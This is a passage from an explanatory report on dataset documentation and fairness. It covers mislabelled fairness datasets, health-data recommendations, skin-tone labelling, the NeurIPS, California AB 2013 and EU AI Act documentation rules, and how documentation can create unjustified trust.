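| Adult | Answers to a US census survey in March 1994 | Whether a person's income was above $50,000 | Fairness results are very sensitive to the arbitrary $50,000 threshold |
| COMPAS | Defendants in Broward County, Florida, from 2013 and 2014 | Whether police arrested the defendant again within two years | Arrests depend partly on where and how police work |
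| German Credit | Loans from a German bank between 1973 and 1975 | Whether the borrower paid every instalment on time | The data do not reliably show the borrower's sex |

The German Credit dataset is a clear case of documentation leading to bad fairness research. One of its columns combines sex and marital status. According to the original documentation, each code in that column applied only to men or only to women, but one code covered both single men and women who were married, separated or divorced. Many researchers used the column to compare men with women, so the groups they compared were not correctly separated by sex. Some continued to do this years after a corrected description came out in 2019.

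Another mistake in the same documentation reversed the codes for foreign workers, so that fewer than 5% of the borrowers appeared to be German. That low share should have made users suspicious, though the reversal does not change a model's numerical results.

The COMPAS dataset uses arrests to identify reoffenders, but arrests are an imperfect measure of crime. Suppose that 40% of defendants in each of two neighbourhoods reoffend, but police arrest three-quarters of the reoffenders in one and half in the other. The dataset would record reoffending rates of 30% and 20%. A model that correctly gave both neighbourhoods the same risk would seem to treat the second one unfairly. Users can learn from a datasheet that the label means "arrested again", but not which of the other defendants committed crimes without being caught.

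Fabris and colleagues call these failures documentation debt, which they divide into missing information and information that exists but does not reach the people who need it. The problem with the data on sex in German Credit is now the second kind. Better documentation was available, but researchers had an incentive to keep using the datasets used in influential earlier papers.

### When the choice of dataset changes the result

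Researchers who test their methods on only a few datasets may recommend a method that works poorly on others. In *Bias Begins with Data*, Simson, Fabris and colleagues (2025) used FairGround, a collection of 44 tabular datasets, to measure how much results vary. They combined the datasets with different group attributes, such as sex or age, to create 136 test scenarios. In each scenario they trained an ordinary model and seven models that each used a different method to reduce bias. They did this five times, training 5,440 models in total.

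One fairness measure was the demographic parity difference, the gap between groups in the share of people who receive a positive prediction. For example, if a model approves loans for 60% of men and 45% of women, the difference is 15 percentage points. Another measure, the equalized odds difference, compares groups on how often the model is right about people who should receive a positive prediction and how often it is wrong about people who should not.

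No method was consistently the best, and the rankings changed considerably between scenarios. Many methods changed the scores by no more than 0.01, too little to matter. Larger gains in fairness often came with lower accuracy. A researcher who tested a method only on Adult, COMPAS and German Credit could therefore reach a conclusion that did not hold for other data.

FairGround also provides some evidence that metadata can help people choose a method. Its software calculates 27 facts about each dataset, such as the proportion of missing values and the size of each group. Simson and colleagues trained simple models on these facts to predict how well each method would work, and the predictions explained a substantial part of the variation. For every method, it mattered how well the other columns predicted group membership. If job titles and working hours largely reveal a person's sex, deleting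 the sex column will not stop a model from treating men and women differently.

Software calculated these facts from the data, so written documentation might not have the same value. Nobody has tested whether people who see these facts choose better methods. The experiment also reduced each group attribute to a majority and a minority, which could hide differences within the minority. Nearly 60% of the datasets came from the United States, so the rankings might change again with more data from elsewhere.

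### Recommendations for health data

STANDING Together, an international project on health data, made 29 recommendations on what datasets should record about groups and what developers should do with that information. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* (Alderman, Palmer and colleagues, 2024) sets out 18 for people who create datasets and 11 for those who use them.

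For the 1,000 skin photographs, the publisher would report how many patients were in each skin-tone group, how patients were assigned to groups, and how many had no recorded skin tone. It would also list any missing groups and say whether some patients had less accurate tests than others. Before testing the model, the developer would name the groups for which it might perform poorly. The developer would then report the model's performance for each group, with its margin of error, and look for gaps in other groups.

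The recommendations also cover bias in the labels. Alderman and colleagues give the example of a program that helped allocate healthcare in the United States by using past healthcare costs to estimate how ill people were. Because the health system had spent too little on Black patients, the program systematically underestimated their needs. Adding more records of Black patients would not have solved this, because those records would have had the same biased label. Once researchers discovered the problem, the program's designers could reduce it by changing what the program predicted.

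Developers should report any method they use to change a model's performance across groups, but STANDING Together does not endorse such methods because researchers still disagree about their validity. FairGround's unstable rankings support that caution.

More than 350 people contributed to the project. Online, 194 people voted in the first round and 71 in the last, and 26 people then settled the final list at a meeting. This process is a good way to learn what experts and patients consider important, but the project did not test whether following the recommendations makes models fairer.

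A year later, Laws and Cockburn (2025) reported in *Data Fit for Health Equity* that medical regulators in the UK and Australia had acknowledged the recommendations. But people still lacked tools to help them follow the recommendations, and full implementation could be expensive. Laws helped write the recommendations, and both Laws and Cockburn expect patients to benefit only in the medium to long term.

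### Private, disputed and mistaken labels

Group labels can harm the people they describe. In COMPAS, race and criminal history appear alongside obvious identifiers, so the defendants are easy to identify. Alderman and colleagues point out that a record of someone's sexual orientation could lead to imprisonment or execution in some countries. When labels could endanger people, STANDING Together recommends publishing only totals for the whole dataset.

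Publishing only the total number of people in each demographic group protects them better than labeling each record, but outsiders can't use totals to measure how well a model performs on each group. As a compromise, the publisher could keep the labels private, test other people's models and release scores only for groups above a certain size. The right choice depends on the attribute. A photograph of a mole already shows the patient's skin tone, so a skin-tone label reveals little more, while a label for religion or sexual orientation could reveal a great deal.

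People also disagree about which categories to use. *Algorithmic Bias in AI-Based Diagnostic Models* notes that Fitzpatrick types were not designed as a general scale of skin tone, and that researchers have questioned whether they are valid and repeatable enough for testing fairness. Critics also object that the scale distinguishes lighter skin tones more finely than darker ones. Race is a poor substitute because people of the same race can have very different skin tones, and racial categories differ between countries.

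The choice of skin type categories can affect both a model and its evaluation. King (2025), in *The Impact of Skin Tone Label Granularity on the Performance and Fairness*, trained models to tell benign from malignant lesions using images from particular groups of skin types. Merging types 1 and 2 with types 3 and 4 sometimes made the models worse. *Mitigating Individual Skin Tone Bias in Skin Lesion Classification through Distribution-Aware Reweighting* (2025) reports that averages for each skin type can hide differences within it. Models risked being less accurate for people whose skin tone was unusual for their group, even when that group was in the majority.

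If a dataset has no group labels, a developer may try to infer them. *Skin Tone in the Wild* (2026) tested software that classifies people in everyday photographs into ten skin tones. Traditional methods based on colour measurements were unreliable on new photographs, and earlier machine learning methods did only modestly well. A model trained on a new, more varied dataset did best, but the task remained difficult.

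Even fairly accurate skin-tone labels can hide much of a gap in a model's accuracy. Suppose that software labels the 1,000 test photographs and gets 10% of each group wrong, marking 90 light-skin photographs as dark and 10 dark-skin photographs as light. The "dark" group now has 90 photographs of each skin tone. If the labelling mistakes are unrelated to the model's mistakes, the model's accuracy on this group is 81%, halfway between its 70% accuracy on dark skin and 92% on light skin. Its accuracy on the "light" group is about 91.7%, so the apparent gap is about 11 points instead of 22.

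Labels that are 90% accurate therefore halve the measured gap in this example, because the light-skin group is so much larger that its mislabelled members make up a large share of the people labelled as dark-skinned. A publisher who infers labels should say so and estimate the error rate, ideally by checking a sample against what the people in the photographs report about themselves.

### Who acts on a known gap

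Describing a bias in a dataset does not remove it, as Reid and Williams (2023) point out in *Right the Docs*, a study of the voice datasets that companies use to build products such as virtual assistants. Someone who reads that a dataset contains few speakers with a certain accent still has to rebalance the data, record more speakers or adjust the model. From interviews with 13 practitioners and documents for nine datasets, they conclude that existing documentation often makes this work harder. The documents describe speakers so differently that practitioners cannot readily compare datasets. One interviewee needed speakers' gender to balance the training data and test the system, but sometimes had to search deep in the data for it and sometimes never found it.

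The tests on DDI provide direct evidence that group information can reveal gaps, and the experiment by Cowgill and colleagues provides direct evidence that representative training data can make models less biased. The evidence that discovering a problem leads to correcting it is much weaker, since the engineers in Boyd's experiment only made plans. As with reliability, none of these studies compares models built with and without dataset documentation.

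The corrected description of German Credit gives reason to doubt that publishing documentation is enough to change what developers do. Repositories could rely less on each developer's initiative by automatically running a disaggregated evaluation whenever someone submits a model for a dataset with suitable group labels. The developer would then see the 70% next to the 89.8%, but someone would still have to find and photograph the patients missing from the dataset.

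## Rules that require documentation, and what they have produced

When documentation is voluntary, publishers tend to leave out the same things, such as the collection period and the uses they advise against. A leading conference and several governments now require documentation from dataset publishers or from companies that train models. The main rules differ in who must write the documentation, what it must cover, who checks it and the consequences of not complying.

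| Rule | Who must document | What they must provide | Who checks | Possible result of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2026 | Authors who submit a new dataset | A Croissant file with responsible-AI fields | Software and reviewers | Rejection of the paper |
| California's AB 2013 | Developers of generative AI that Californians can use | A public summary covering 12 topics | The state's Justice Department | A lawsuit under a separate law |
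| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Companies that provide the models | A public summary that follows a template | The European Commission | A fine |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Companies that provide the systems | Technical documentation for regulators | Assessors and national regulators | A fine or a ban on sales |

Only the NeurIPS rule applies directly to people who publish datasets. The laws affect open datasets mainly because companies that train models on them need to know what they have downloaded.

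### What NeurIPS requires from dataset authors

NeurIPS (2025) began requiring a machine-readable Croissant file with each new dataset, and added responsible-AI fields for 2026. Vanschoren, Palla and colleagues (2026) gave the reason in *Responsible AI metadata requirements for the Evaluations and Datasets Track NeurIPS 2026*: researchers who know how a dataset was made and what its limits are should be less likely to misuse it or draw misleading conclusions.

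In its hosting guidelines, NeurIPS (2026) sets out the minimum that authors must provide:

- limitations, including uses they advise against;
- known or suspected biases;
- any personal or sensitive information in the data;
- what the data are meant to measure, with evidence that they do measure it;
- possible good and bad effects on society;
- whether any of the data are synthetic, meaning that software generated them;
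- links to any datasets from which this one derives;
- how they collected, labelled and cleaned the data, and when.

This is far more than publishers usually provide. The links to source datasets could preserve some of the information that people lose when they merge data. The researcher who combined the apple leaf photographs with nine other collections would have to link to the dataset she used. But if she had used the teacher's copy, the link would lead to a page with a blank licence field and no mention of the lab.

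Authors run their file through an online validator, which checks that the file is valid and sufficiently complete and that a program can load the data. Reviewers see the same results and check that the responsible-AI information is present. If the file is invalid or the data are inaccessible, the organisers may reject the paper without a full review. They may also reject a paper for missing responsible-AI fields. The NeurIPS (2026) call for papers requires a small sample of any dataset larger than 4 GB, so that reviewers can inspect its quality.

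These checks make documentation hard to leave out, because the validator can detect an empty field. The documentation can still be poor, though, and the validator cannot detect a false answer. A reviewer who looks at the data might suspect one, but in NeurIPS's survey of the 2025 track, 11% of the 155 reviewers who responded had judged the datasets from the papers alone.

If a paper had three reviewers, each with an independent 11% chance of not looking at the dataset, no reviewer would look at about one dataset in 750. The real share is probably higher, since a broken link or an enormous file would deter all three. Reviewers who do look usually can't tell who labelled the data.

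In the same survey, 63% of authors rated the 2025 hosting and metadata requirements effective or very effective at improving quality standards, and 16% were neutral. Citing surveys that NeurIPS ran after acceptance decisions, Arda and colleagues report that 16% of authors had difficulties with submission, mainly with hosting limits and creating the Croissant file. These figures do not measure how much work the 2026 rule adds, because in 2025 authors needed only the core fields, which the main hosting sites generate automatically. Authors have to complete the responsible-AI fields themselves.

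Researchers could study the new rule's effect by checking samples of the documentation from 2025 and 2026 against the papers and the data, counting both false answers and empty fields. The rule might not explain every difference between the two years, because NeurIPS also widened the track's scope and made anonymous authorship the default in 2026.

### Repositories, funders and government portals

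Most people who publish datasets never submit a paper to NeurIPS, but many use a repository's upload form, so repositories could reach far more of them than a conference can. Currently, Kaggle, Hugging Face, OpenML and Harvard Dataverse fill in only the core Croissant fields, and Hugging Face lets users publish a dataset without a card.

Rondina and colleagues' audit of repositories suggests that users would probably fill in a compulsory field. If Hugging Face required a collection period, nearly every new dataset would have one, though some users would type anything to get past the form. An "unknown" option would help, because users who don't know the period could say so.

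Research funders often ask applicants for a data management plan. Since 2023, the US National Institutes of Health has required grant applicants to explain how they will manage and share their data, including what metadata and documentation they will provide. Applicants write the plan before they collect the data, when they can still arrange to record what the documentation will need. But the plan helps later users of the dataset only if the researchers carry it out.

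Governments also set metadata rules for their own open data, mainly to help people find it. Under the OPEN Government Data Act of 2019, US federal agencies must list their datasets in a public catalogue. The catalogue's metadata standard has required basics such as a title, description, keywords, publisher and date of last change. These fields do not show how an agency chose its sample or who was left out of it.

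The US government has no equivalent rule for AI training data in general. Reynolds-Cuéllar and colleagues found that two successive administrations had prioritized data transparency, but that the federal government had no concrete guidelines on which documentation format to use and no oversight to ensure compliance.

### California's AB 2013

California's AB 2013 took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. Developers must post a "high-level summary" of their training data on their websites before they offer a system, or a substantial update to one, to Californians.

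*Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that California's training data law covers releases since the start of 2022, including free ones. The law exempts some systems for security, aviation and national defence, but not small companies or open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. *Exploring California’s Generative AI Training Data Transparency Act* (Sharron, Waldmann Agarwal and Fattal, 2026) adds that the law also applies to companies that fine-tune or substantially modify a model.

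If a small company fine-tunes an open-weight chatbot to answer apple growers' questions and puts it online, AB 2013 would seem to apply. The company can describe the orchard data it added, but may not know what data the original developer used. A federal judge has declined to decide how the law treats systems built on other developers' models, because the company that raised the question had not shown that it had any such systems.

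*California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026) quotes a court order that lists the law's 12 topics, some of which overlap with the NeurIPS fields.

| Information | NeurIPS 2026 | AB 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Links to source datasets | Sources or owners of the datasets |
| Purpose | Uses for which the data are valid, with evidence | How the datasets serve the system's purpose |
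| Amount | Not among the minimum fields | Number of data points, which may be a range |
| Kinds of data | Data type of every field | Types of data points |
| Rights | Licence | Whether the data include copyrighted, trademarked or patented material, and whether the developer bought or licensed them |
| People | Personal or sensitive information | Whether the data include personal or aggregate consumer information |
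| Cleaning | Steps taken | Whether the developer modified the data, and why |
| Dates | Collection period | Collection period and date of first use |
| Synthetic data | Whether the dataset contains any | Whether the developer used any |
| Labelling quality | Instructions, checks and agreement between labellers | Not listed |
| Limitations and biases | Required | Not listed |

AB 2013's list is not exhaustive, but it leaves out labelling quality, limitations and biases. This omission is serious because a summary without them is little help in judging whether a model is reliable or fair. A company that trained on much of the web can also truthfully answer "yes" to the copyright question without telling an illustrator whether it used her drawings.

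The law might nevertheless improve open datasets. It requires developers to give the collection period for their training data, which most dataset papers and download pages in the earlier audits lacked. Developers therefore have a reason to prefer datasets with collection dates, or to ask publishers for them. They would probably do so only if California required dates for each dataset, because otherwise a company could give one broad range for all its data.

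AB 2013 sets no penalties. An analysis for a legislative committee identified California's Unfair Competition Law as a likely way to enforce it, and the state's Justice Department has requested money for monitoring and enforcement.

### What developers have disclosed

Early disclosures contain little detail. Will Orr's *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* (2026) uses OpenAI's disclosure as an example, and Popular AI describes the same document. OpenAI's answers on six of the 12 topics show how general a summary can be.

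| Topic in AB 2013 | OpenAI's disclosure |
|---|---|
| Sources or owners | Broad groups, such as public internet material, partners' data and data from users and human trainers |
| Bought or licensed data | Includes datasets licensed from third parties |
| Copyright | No explicit notice to copyright holders about whether it used their work |
| Personal information | No explicit notice of whether the data captured private information |
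| Collection period | Began around 2018 |
| Synthetic data | Includes some |

The disclosure groups data across OpenAI's systems, so a reader cannot tell from these categories which data went into which model. The start date excludes almost nothing a user might want to check. Someone testing a model on a public dataset also cannot tell whether the model was trained on it, so they cannot rule out leakage.

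Popular AI points out that a summary can give an illustrator a source and a collection period to investigate. This modest benefit depends on the summary naming a more specific source than "public internet material". xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, also disclosed only broad categories of data, including public internet data and third-party material.

Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index scores AI companies on how much they disclose. Orr reports that the December 2025 edition found training data to be among the most opaque aspects of AI systems, especially how companies acquired the data and what characteristics it had. AB 2013 took effect the following month, so this edition provides a baseline for judging the law. A later edition could show whether the law has worked if it scored the same companies on the same questions.

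### The developers' objections and the xAI lawsuit

xAI sued California on December 29, 2025, and published its own limited disclosure the next day. It argues in xAI's *Plaintiff X.AI LLC’s Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) that developers spend heavily to find good data that their rivals do not use. A public account of those sources would give competitors a "roadmap", while consumers care much more about how well a model performs.

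xAI is probably right that most people choose a chatbot by trying it. But a test score can mislead a buyer who doesn't know where the training data came from, as the pneumonia models showed. A summary as general as OpenAI's would not help such a buyer, so xAI's objection is stronger against vague summaries than against disclosure in general.

On March 4, 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend enforcement of California's AI training data law while xAI's case continued. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) describes the ruling on each of xAI's three claims.

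| xAI's claim | The judge's view at this stage |
|---|---|
| The law takes its trade secrets without compensation | Datasets could be trade secrets, but xAI had not identified specific ones, such as a unique dataset or an unusual cleaning method |
| The law unconstitutionally compels it to speak | xAI had a "distinct possibility" of winning, but had not shown that it was likely to win |
| The law is too vague | The list of topics probably gives enough guidance, though a fuller record could change this |

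The free-speech claim came closest to succeeding. Bernal treated the summaries as likely commercial speech because they give people information about a product they might use. California must therefore show that the law directly advances a substantial public interest and is no more extensive than necessary. Bernal found it hard to believe that no consumer could use the information, but left open whether evidence might show that high-level summaries have little value.

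Research on documentation could therefore matter in court, but neither Boyd's experiment nor the *RiskRAG* experiment tested whether a short summary of a company's training data helps ordinary consumers make better choices.

xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, heard the case on November 18. It had published no decision as of November 28, according to Popular AI. The appeal concerns only whether to suspend enforcement for now. The lower court has paused its own proceedings, and developers still have to publish their summaries.

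The two sides disagree about how strictly courts should examine the law. xAI wants "strict scrutiny", under which California would need a compelling interest and a rule tightly fitted to it. California wants a less demanding test than Bernal's, as does the Knight Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University. The institute argues in *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) that the law informs users without unduly burdening xAI's speech. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports lawyers' concern that a broad ruling for xAI would also threaten disclosure rules in California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, though a lawyer who supports AB 2013 expects California to win.

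xAI's prediction that AB 2013 "threatens to gut the AI industry" seems exaggerated. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, called the law modest on its face, and the law firm Jones Walker noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had posted disclosures without apparent difficulty. But they may have had so little difficulty because they revealed so little, at least in OpenAI's case. xAI fears that the state could demand more, and one of the appeal judges asked California's lawyer where that power would end.

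California has answered that the law requires only high-level descriptions and that xAI has not named a secret it would have to publish. This is a good defence against the trade-secret claim, but if California wins because general descriptions are enough, it may struggle to demand more specific ones later, which could make the law less useful.

The difficulty of compliance is a more serious objection to another California bill, AB 412, which would require developers to identify the copyrighted works they used. Techdirt's *California’s AB 412 Still Demands AI Developers Do The Impossible* (2026) argues that this information often does not exist and that developers cannot realistically obtain it. This is largely convincing for text from millions of web pages, because copyright applies without registration and developers therefore have no complete list of works and owners to check against. AB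 2013 is much easier to comply with because developers need only disclose whether their datasets include protected material.

Orr argues that copyright lawsuits have also given developers a reason to keep training data secret. A company that named Books3, a collection of pirated books, in a public summary would give the authors' lawyers useful evidence. This risk explains why companies prefer to describe their data in broad categories, but it is a poor argument against disclosure, since authors can hardly enforce their rights if they can't find out who used their books.

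### The European rules

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their training content. The European Commission issued a template for the summary in July 2025. Providers must name the large public datasets they used and list the top 10% of the web domains they scraped, by amount of content. Small companies can list fewer domains.

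A dataset publisher can therefore learn more from a properly completed European summary than from OpenAI's broad categories. But small publishers may still not find their websites listed. A developer that scraped a million domains would list 100,000 of them, and the apple leaf lab's website probably wouldn't be included.

Open-source models are only partly exempt. Unless a model poses what the Act calls systemic risk, its provider can skip some technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model, but must still publish the summary. The Commission began enforcing the rules for general-purpose models in August 2026. It can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, a much clearer penalty than California's regulators have.

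The Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, require more than disclosure. Providers must examine their data for biases and gaps, and the data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible. If a company trained a high-risk skin-cancer model on almost no photographs of dark skin, and the model was meant for patients with dark skin, the company would have to address the gap as well as disclose it. High-risk open-source systems must meet the same requirements.

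Providers of high-risk systems must also prepare technical documentation. Where relevant, this includes datasheets describing where the data came from and how they were selected, labelled and cleaned. Regulators can read this documentation, but providers do not have to publish it, so someone who downloads the same open dataset for another purpose may learn nothing from it.

EU lawmakers have postponed these duties to December 2027 for most high-risk uses and to August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. So there is no compliance record yet for the rules most likely to make companies correct their data, not just describe it.

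### Reasons that a list of contents leaves out

Orr thinks more detailed lists would not solve the main problem, because people also need to know why developers included or excluded particular data. Suppose a company tries to remove pornography from its training text by deleting every page that contains certain anatomical words. It would also delete many pages about breast cancer and sex education. A doctor would see a reason to object if the company explained the filter and its purpose, but not if its summary mentioned only "filtering for inappropriate content."

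Orr gives the example of web crawlers. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI run their own, but outsiders do not know how these crawlers find new pages or decide which to collect first. Research on other crawlers suggests that such choices can favour older, well-linked pages in English from established institutions. A list of the domains collected would show part of any such imbalance, but not whether the company intended it, overlooked it or tried to correct it.

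Documentation written after a dataset is built can also make the work seem more orderly than it was. Orr argues that developers build datasets through improvised decisions, then describe the process as a series of sensible steps, so readers don't realise that the developers could have chosen differently.

This criticism fits the disclosures better than it fits AB 2013 itself, which does require some reasons. Developers must explain how their datasets serve the system's purpose and why they cleaned or modified the data. California could ask for better answers without a new law, if the courts allow it.

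The reasons for choices about a dataset are also harder to verify than its contents. An auditor with access to the data can count the pages from a domain, but a company can invent a respectable motive for a choice it made to save money. Notes made during the work would be more credible than an explanation written for publication, and Gebru and colleagues designed datasheets for creators to fill in as they work. Developers would have good reason not to publish such notes, which could reveal trade secrets and help people sue them. A regulator or independent auditor could read the notes in confidence instead, which would protect the secrets but leave the public to rely on that reader's judgement.

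## How documentation can create false assurance

Rules like those at NeurIPS will lead more publishers to write documentation, and some readers will conclude more from it than they should. False assurance is confidence in a dataset that its documentation produces but does not justify. It can arise in four ways:

- Readers take the existence of a card as proof that somebody checked the data.
- Readers mistake a large amount of detail for quality.
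- The data or the world changes, and the card stays the same.
- An organisation completes the form and treats its duty as done.

A dishonest publisher could exploit any of these, but none of them requires dishonesty.

### What the existence of a card shows

Suppose, as an invented example, that 30% of datasets have a serious defect, and that 50% of the defective datasets and 60% of the sound ones have cards. Careful publishers would then be only slightly more likely to write a card. Out of 1,000 datasets, the split would be as follows:

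| | With a card | Without a card | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defective | 150 | 150 | 300 |
| Sound | 420 | 280 | 700 |
| Total | 570 | 430 | 1,000 |

Of the 570 datasets with a card, 150 are defective, or about 26%. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability when new evidence arrives, gives the same answer:

(0.3 × 0.5) ÷ (0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.6) = 0.15 ÷ 0.57 ≈ 26%

Finding a card should therefore lower a reader's estimate of the risk that a dataset is defective only from 30% to 26%. But suppose the reader assumes that publishers check their data before writing a card, so that only 10% of defective datasets get one. Replacing 0.5 with 0.1 in the formula gives 0.03 ÷ 0.45, or about 7%. The mistaken assumption makes the reader underestimate the risk almost fourfold.

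That mistake could be expensive. If a thorough check costs $1,000 and always finds the defect, and an undetected defect costs $10,000, the check is worth paying for when the chance of a defect is above 10%. A reader who believes the 7% figure will skip the check, at an expected cost of about $2,600.

The same reader also overestimates the chance that a dataset without a card has a defect. The true chance is 150 in 430, or 35%, but the reader's assumption implies 49%.

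How strongly a card's existence indicates that a dataset is sound depends only on how many times more likely sound datasets are to have cards than defective ones. If both were equally likely to have them, a card's existence would be no evidence of quality. Making cards compulsory pushes both rates towards 100%, so a card's existence becomes less reassuring even though readers have more documentation to read.

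Nobody has measured these rates for real datasets. The nearest evidence is the weak link that Kadasi and colleagues found between fuller model cards and better models. At least one reader, an engineer in Boyd's experiment, made the inference in the example and was partly reassured by the datasheet's existence.

### True details that mislead

The clearest experiment on misleading detail used a deliberately unfair model. In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, Correll, Havens and Nourani (July 2026) built a program that predicted that Black men would fail the American bar exam and that everyone else would pass. It was right 93.7% of the time on records of 20,000 real candidates. Because most candidates pass, predicting a pass for everybody would have been right 94.8% of the time.

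The team randomly divided 83 online participants into three groups and asked them to judge whether each of eight candidates would pass. Everyone saw the candidate's profile, the model's prediction and a note that computer scientists at a prestigious university had developed the model. The second group also saw accuracy statistics. The third saw all of this plus charts of the candidate's scores and short profiles of similar candidates. Every detail was true, and none revealed that the model used only race and gender.

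| Measure | Group with the most information | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the model | 82.6% | 69.5% in the other two groups |
| Wrongly followed the model (share of errors) | 89.3% | 75.3% in the other two groups |
| Satisfaction with the explanation | 34.2 | 26.4 in the other two groups |
| Trust in the model | 25.3 | 16.8 in the group with the least information |

The extra detail led people to follow the model on about one more candidate in every eight. Based on the published statistics, the amount of information accounts for roughly 14% of the variation in agreement and 11% of the variation in trust. These effects are substantial for a few charts, but their exact size is uncertain because so few people took part.

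The results on fairness are weaker than the team's introduction suggests. Participants with more information rated the model as fairer across races, at 4.8 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.9. But answers about gender bias, overall bias and ethics did not differ significantly between groups. In written comments, 12 of the 28 people with the least information raised a possible problem with race or gender, more than in either of the other groups. No participant worked out exactly how the model made its predictions.

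Correll and colleagues chose the details in order to mislead and left out the statistics that would have revealed the model's flaws. Their experiment therefore shows that accurate information can create unjustified trust. It does not show how often ordinary documentation does so.

Schoeffer, Machowski and Kuehl (2021) found a similar pattern in a smaller study, *A Study on Fairness and Trust Perceptions in Automated Decision Making*. They gave 58 people different amounts of information about why a program had refused someone a loan. Average trust rose from 2.92 to 3.83 on a five-point scale as the amount of information increased. Some of the extra trust may have been deserved, because participants also said they understood the decision better and the program had no known serious flaw. The researchers urge "utmost caution" because the sample was so small.

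Details about a dataset can mislead in the same way as the 93.7%. Suppose a card reports that two people labelled posts as hateful or harmless and agreed on 84% of them. If each marked 90% of the posts as harmless entirely at random, they would already agree on 82% (0.9² + 0.1²). Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the most that was possible:

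(0.84 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.11

That is barely better than chance, so these labels would be close to worthless.

A carefully documented dataset can still have very inconsistent labels. In *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets*, Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru (2026) audited the Hausa, Swahili and French parts of 20 datasets used to make models safer or to test them. One of these, XTREMESPEECH, a collection of hateful and extreme speech, came with a full data statement, and its creators had recruited local fact-checkers as labellers. Yet in the part from Kenya, the labellers' kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was only 0.13, the lowest in the audit.

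The XTREMESPEECH paper reports and discusses the figure, so the documentation gives readers what they need. But readers may be reassured by a long, conscientious document and never reach the number. Onuoha and colleagues blame the categories more than the labellers, who had to decide whether each passage was derogatory, exclusionary or dangerous.

Even kappa scores are hard to compare without knowing which version of the formula produced them. The audit's two highest scores, 0.75 and 0.66 for Hausa, come from a version that assumes people choosing at random would use every category equally often. In the two-category example, that version would score the same 84% agreement at 0.68 instead of 0.11. If XTREMESPEECH used a stricter version, part of the gap between 0.13 and 0.75 comes from the formula.

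### Disclosure that made people more critical

Better information can also reduce unearned trust in a model. In *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, Kaufman, Endres and colleagues (2025) surveyed 818 people, mostly without machine learning expertise, about a program that recommended loans. They had trained it on census data in which 31% of men but 11% of women qualified, so it favoured men. Each participant saw seven decisions with one of several kinds of chart explaining them.

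People who understood the decisions better trusted the program less. The correlation was modest (−0.28) and arose mainly because people who understood more also noticed more bias. Trust was highest with a kind of chart that left readers to infer how much each fact about the applicant mattered, though people understood it far less well than most of the others.

Follow-up experiments changed one thing at a time. Stating each factor's influence explicitly helped people detect the bias, but the effect was small (0.22 standard deviations). Making the program fairer raised trust by 0.44 standard deviations. A design that made the bias less noticeable also raised trust, by 0.19 standard deviations, even though the program was just as biased. The layout of accurate information can therefore affect whether it properly warns readers.

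But warnings may not lead to better decisions. In *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2024) asked 350 people to judge whether loan applicants would repay on time, with the help of a model biased against women. The model predicted on-time repayment for 60% of the men they saw and 40% of the women. Some participants saw each applicant's gender, while others saw only the applicant's university, and the model marked down graduates of women's colleges.

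| What participants received | When they saw gender | When they saw only the university |
|---|---|---|
| Charts explaining each prediction | Noticed the unfairness more, but accepted fewer women | Did not notice it more, and accepted fewer women |
| The same charts, then a warning about the bias and, for some, which colleges were mostly for women | Accepted more women, but the gap with men did not shrink significantly | Noticed the unfairness more and treated women more equally |

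The charts seem to have helped people justify the model's predictions instead of questioning them. The warning largely undid this damage, but people who received both charts and warnings made decisions no fairer than those who received neither. Even after the warning, one participant wrote that "if the AI is discriminating it probably has a good reason to".

People's existing beliefs also affect how they judge a model. In *Explaining Models* (2019), an experiment on models that were unfair because of biased data, participants' judgements depended on their general trust in such systems and their views about using particular facts, as well as on the kind of explanation they saw.

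These experiments all tested explanations of models or disclosures about them. No participant judged a dataset from its card, so applying the results to dataset documentation is an inference. Developers who choose datasets may be harder to mislead than these participants, because they are usually more expert and can open the files, or easier to mislead, because they often cannot check who collected the data or why. The inference would be easy to test by giving developers the same flawed dataset with a short card, a long card or no card, and counting how many find the flaw.

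If the results do carry over, a card should explain what a fact means for the user. A list of columns that includes "university" would probably alert few people to gender bias. A sentence explaining that this column largely reveals gender for graduates of women's colleges would be more likely to alert them.

### Cards that no longer match

The invented apple leaf dataset has a card describing photographs from two orchards. If the lab adds 2,000 photographs from a third orchard without updating the card, a careful reader will wrongly conclude from a once-accurate document that all the photographs came from two orchards. McMillan-Major, Osei and colleagues (2021) listed this among the risks of documentation in *Reusable Templates and Guides For Documenting Datasets and Models*, which describes the card template they helped develop for Hugging Face.

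Papers are particularly likely to create false assurance because authors rarely revise them after publication. Onuoha and colleagues at first recorded one dataset as covering a language it did not, and missed another language its creators had added in a later release. They found both errors only by reading the repository's version history.

Some descriptions do not match the data users can download. The paper on TukaBench, a set of prompts for testing models' safety, describes 986 prompts in Hausa, but the release contained 300 because the creators had not uploaded two components. The page for NaijaOffens, a collection of offensive posts, lists 17,150 labelled tweets in a folder that does not exist. The pages look normal, so a developer who followed the citation would notice neither problem without checking the files.

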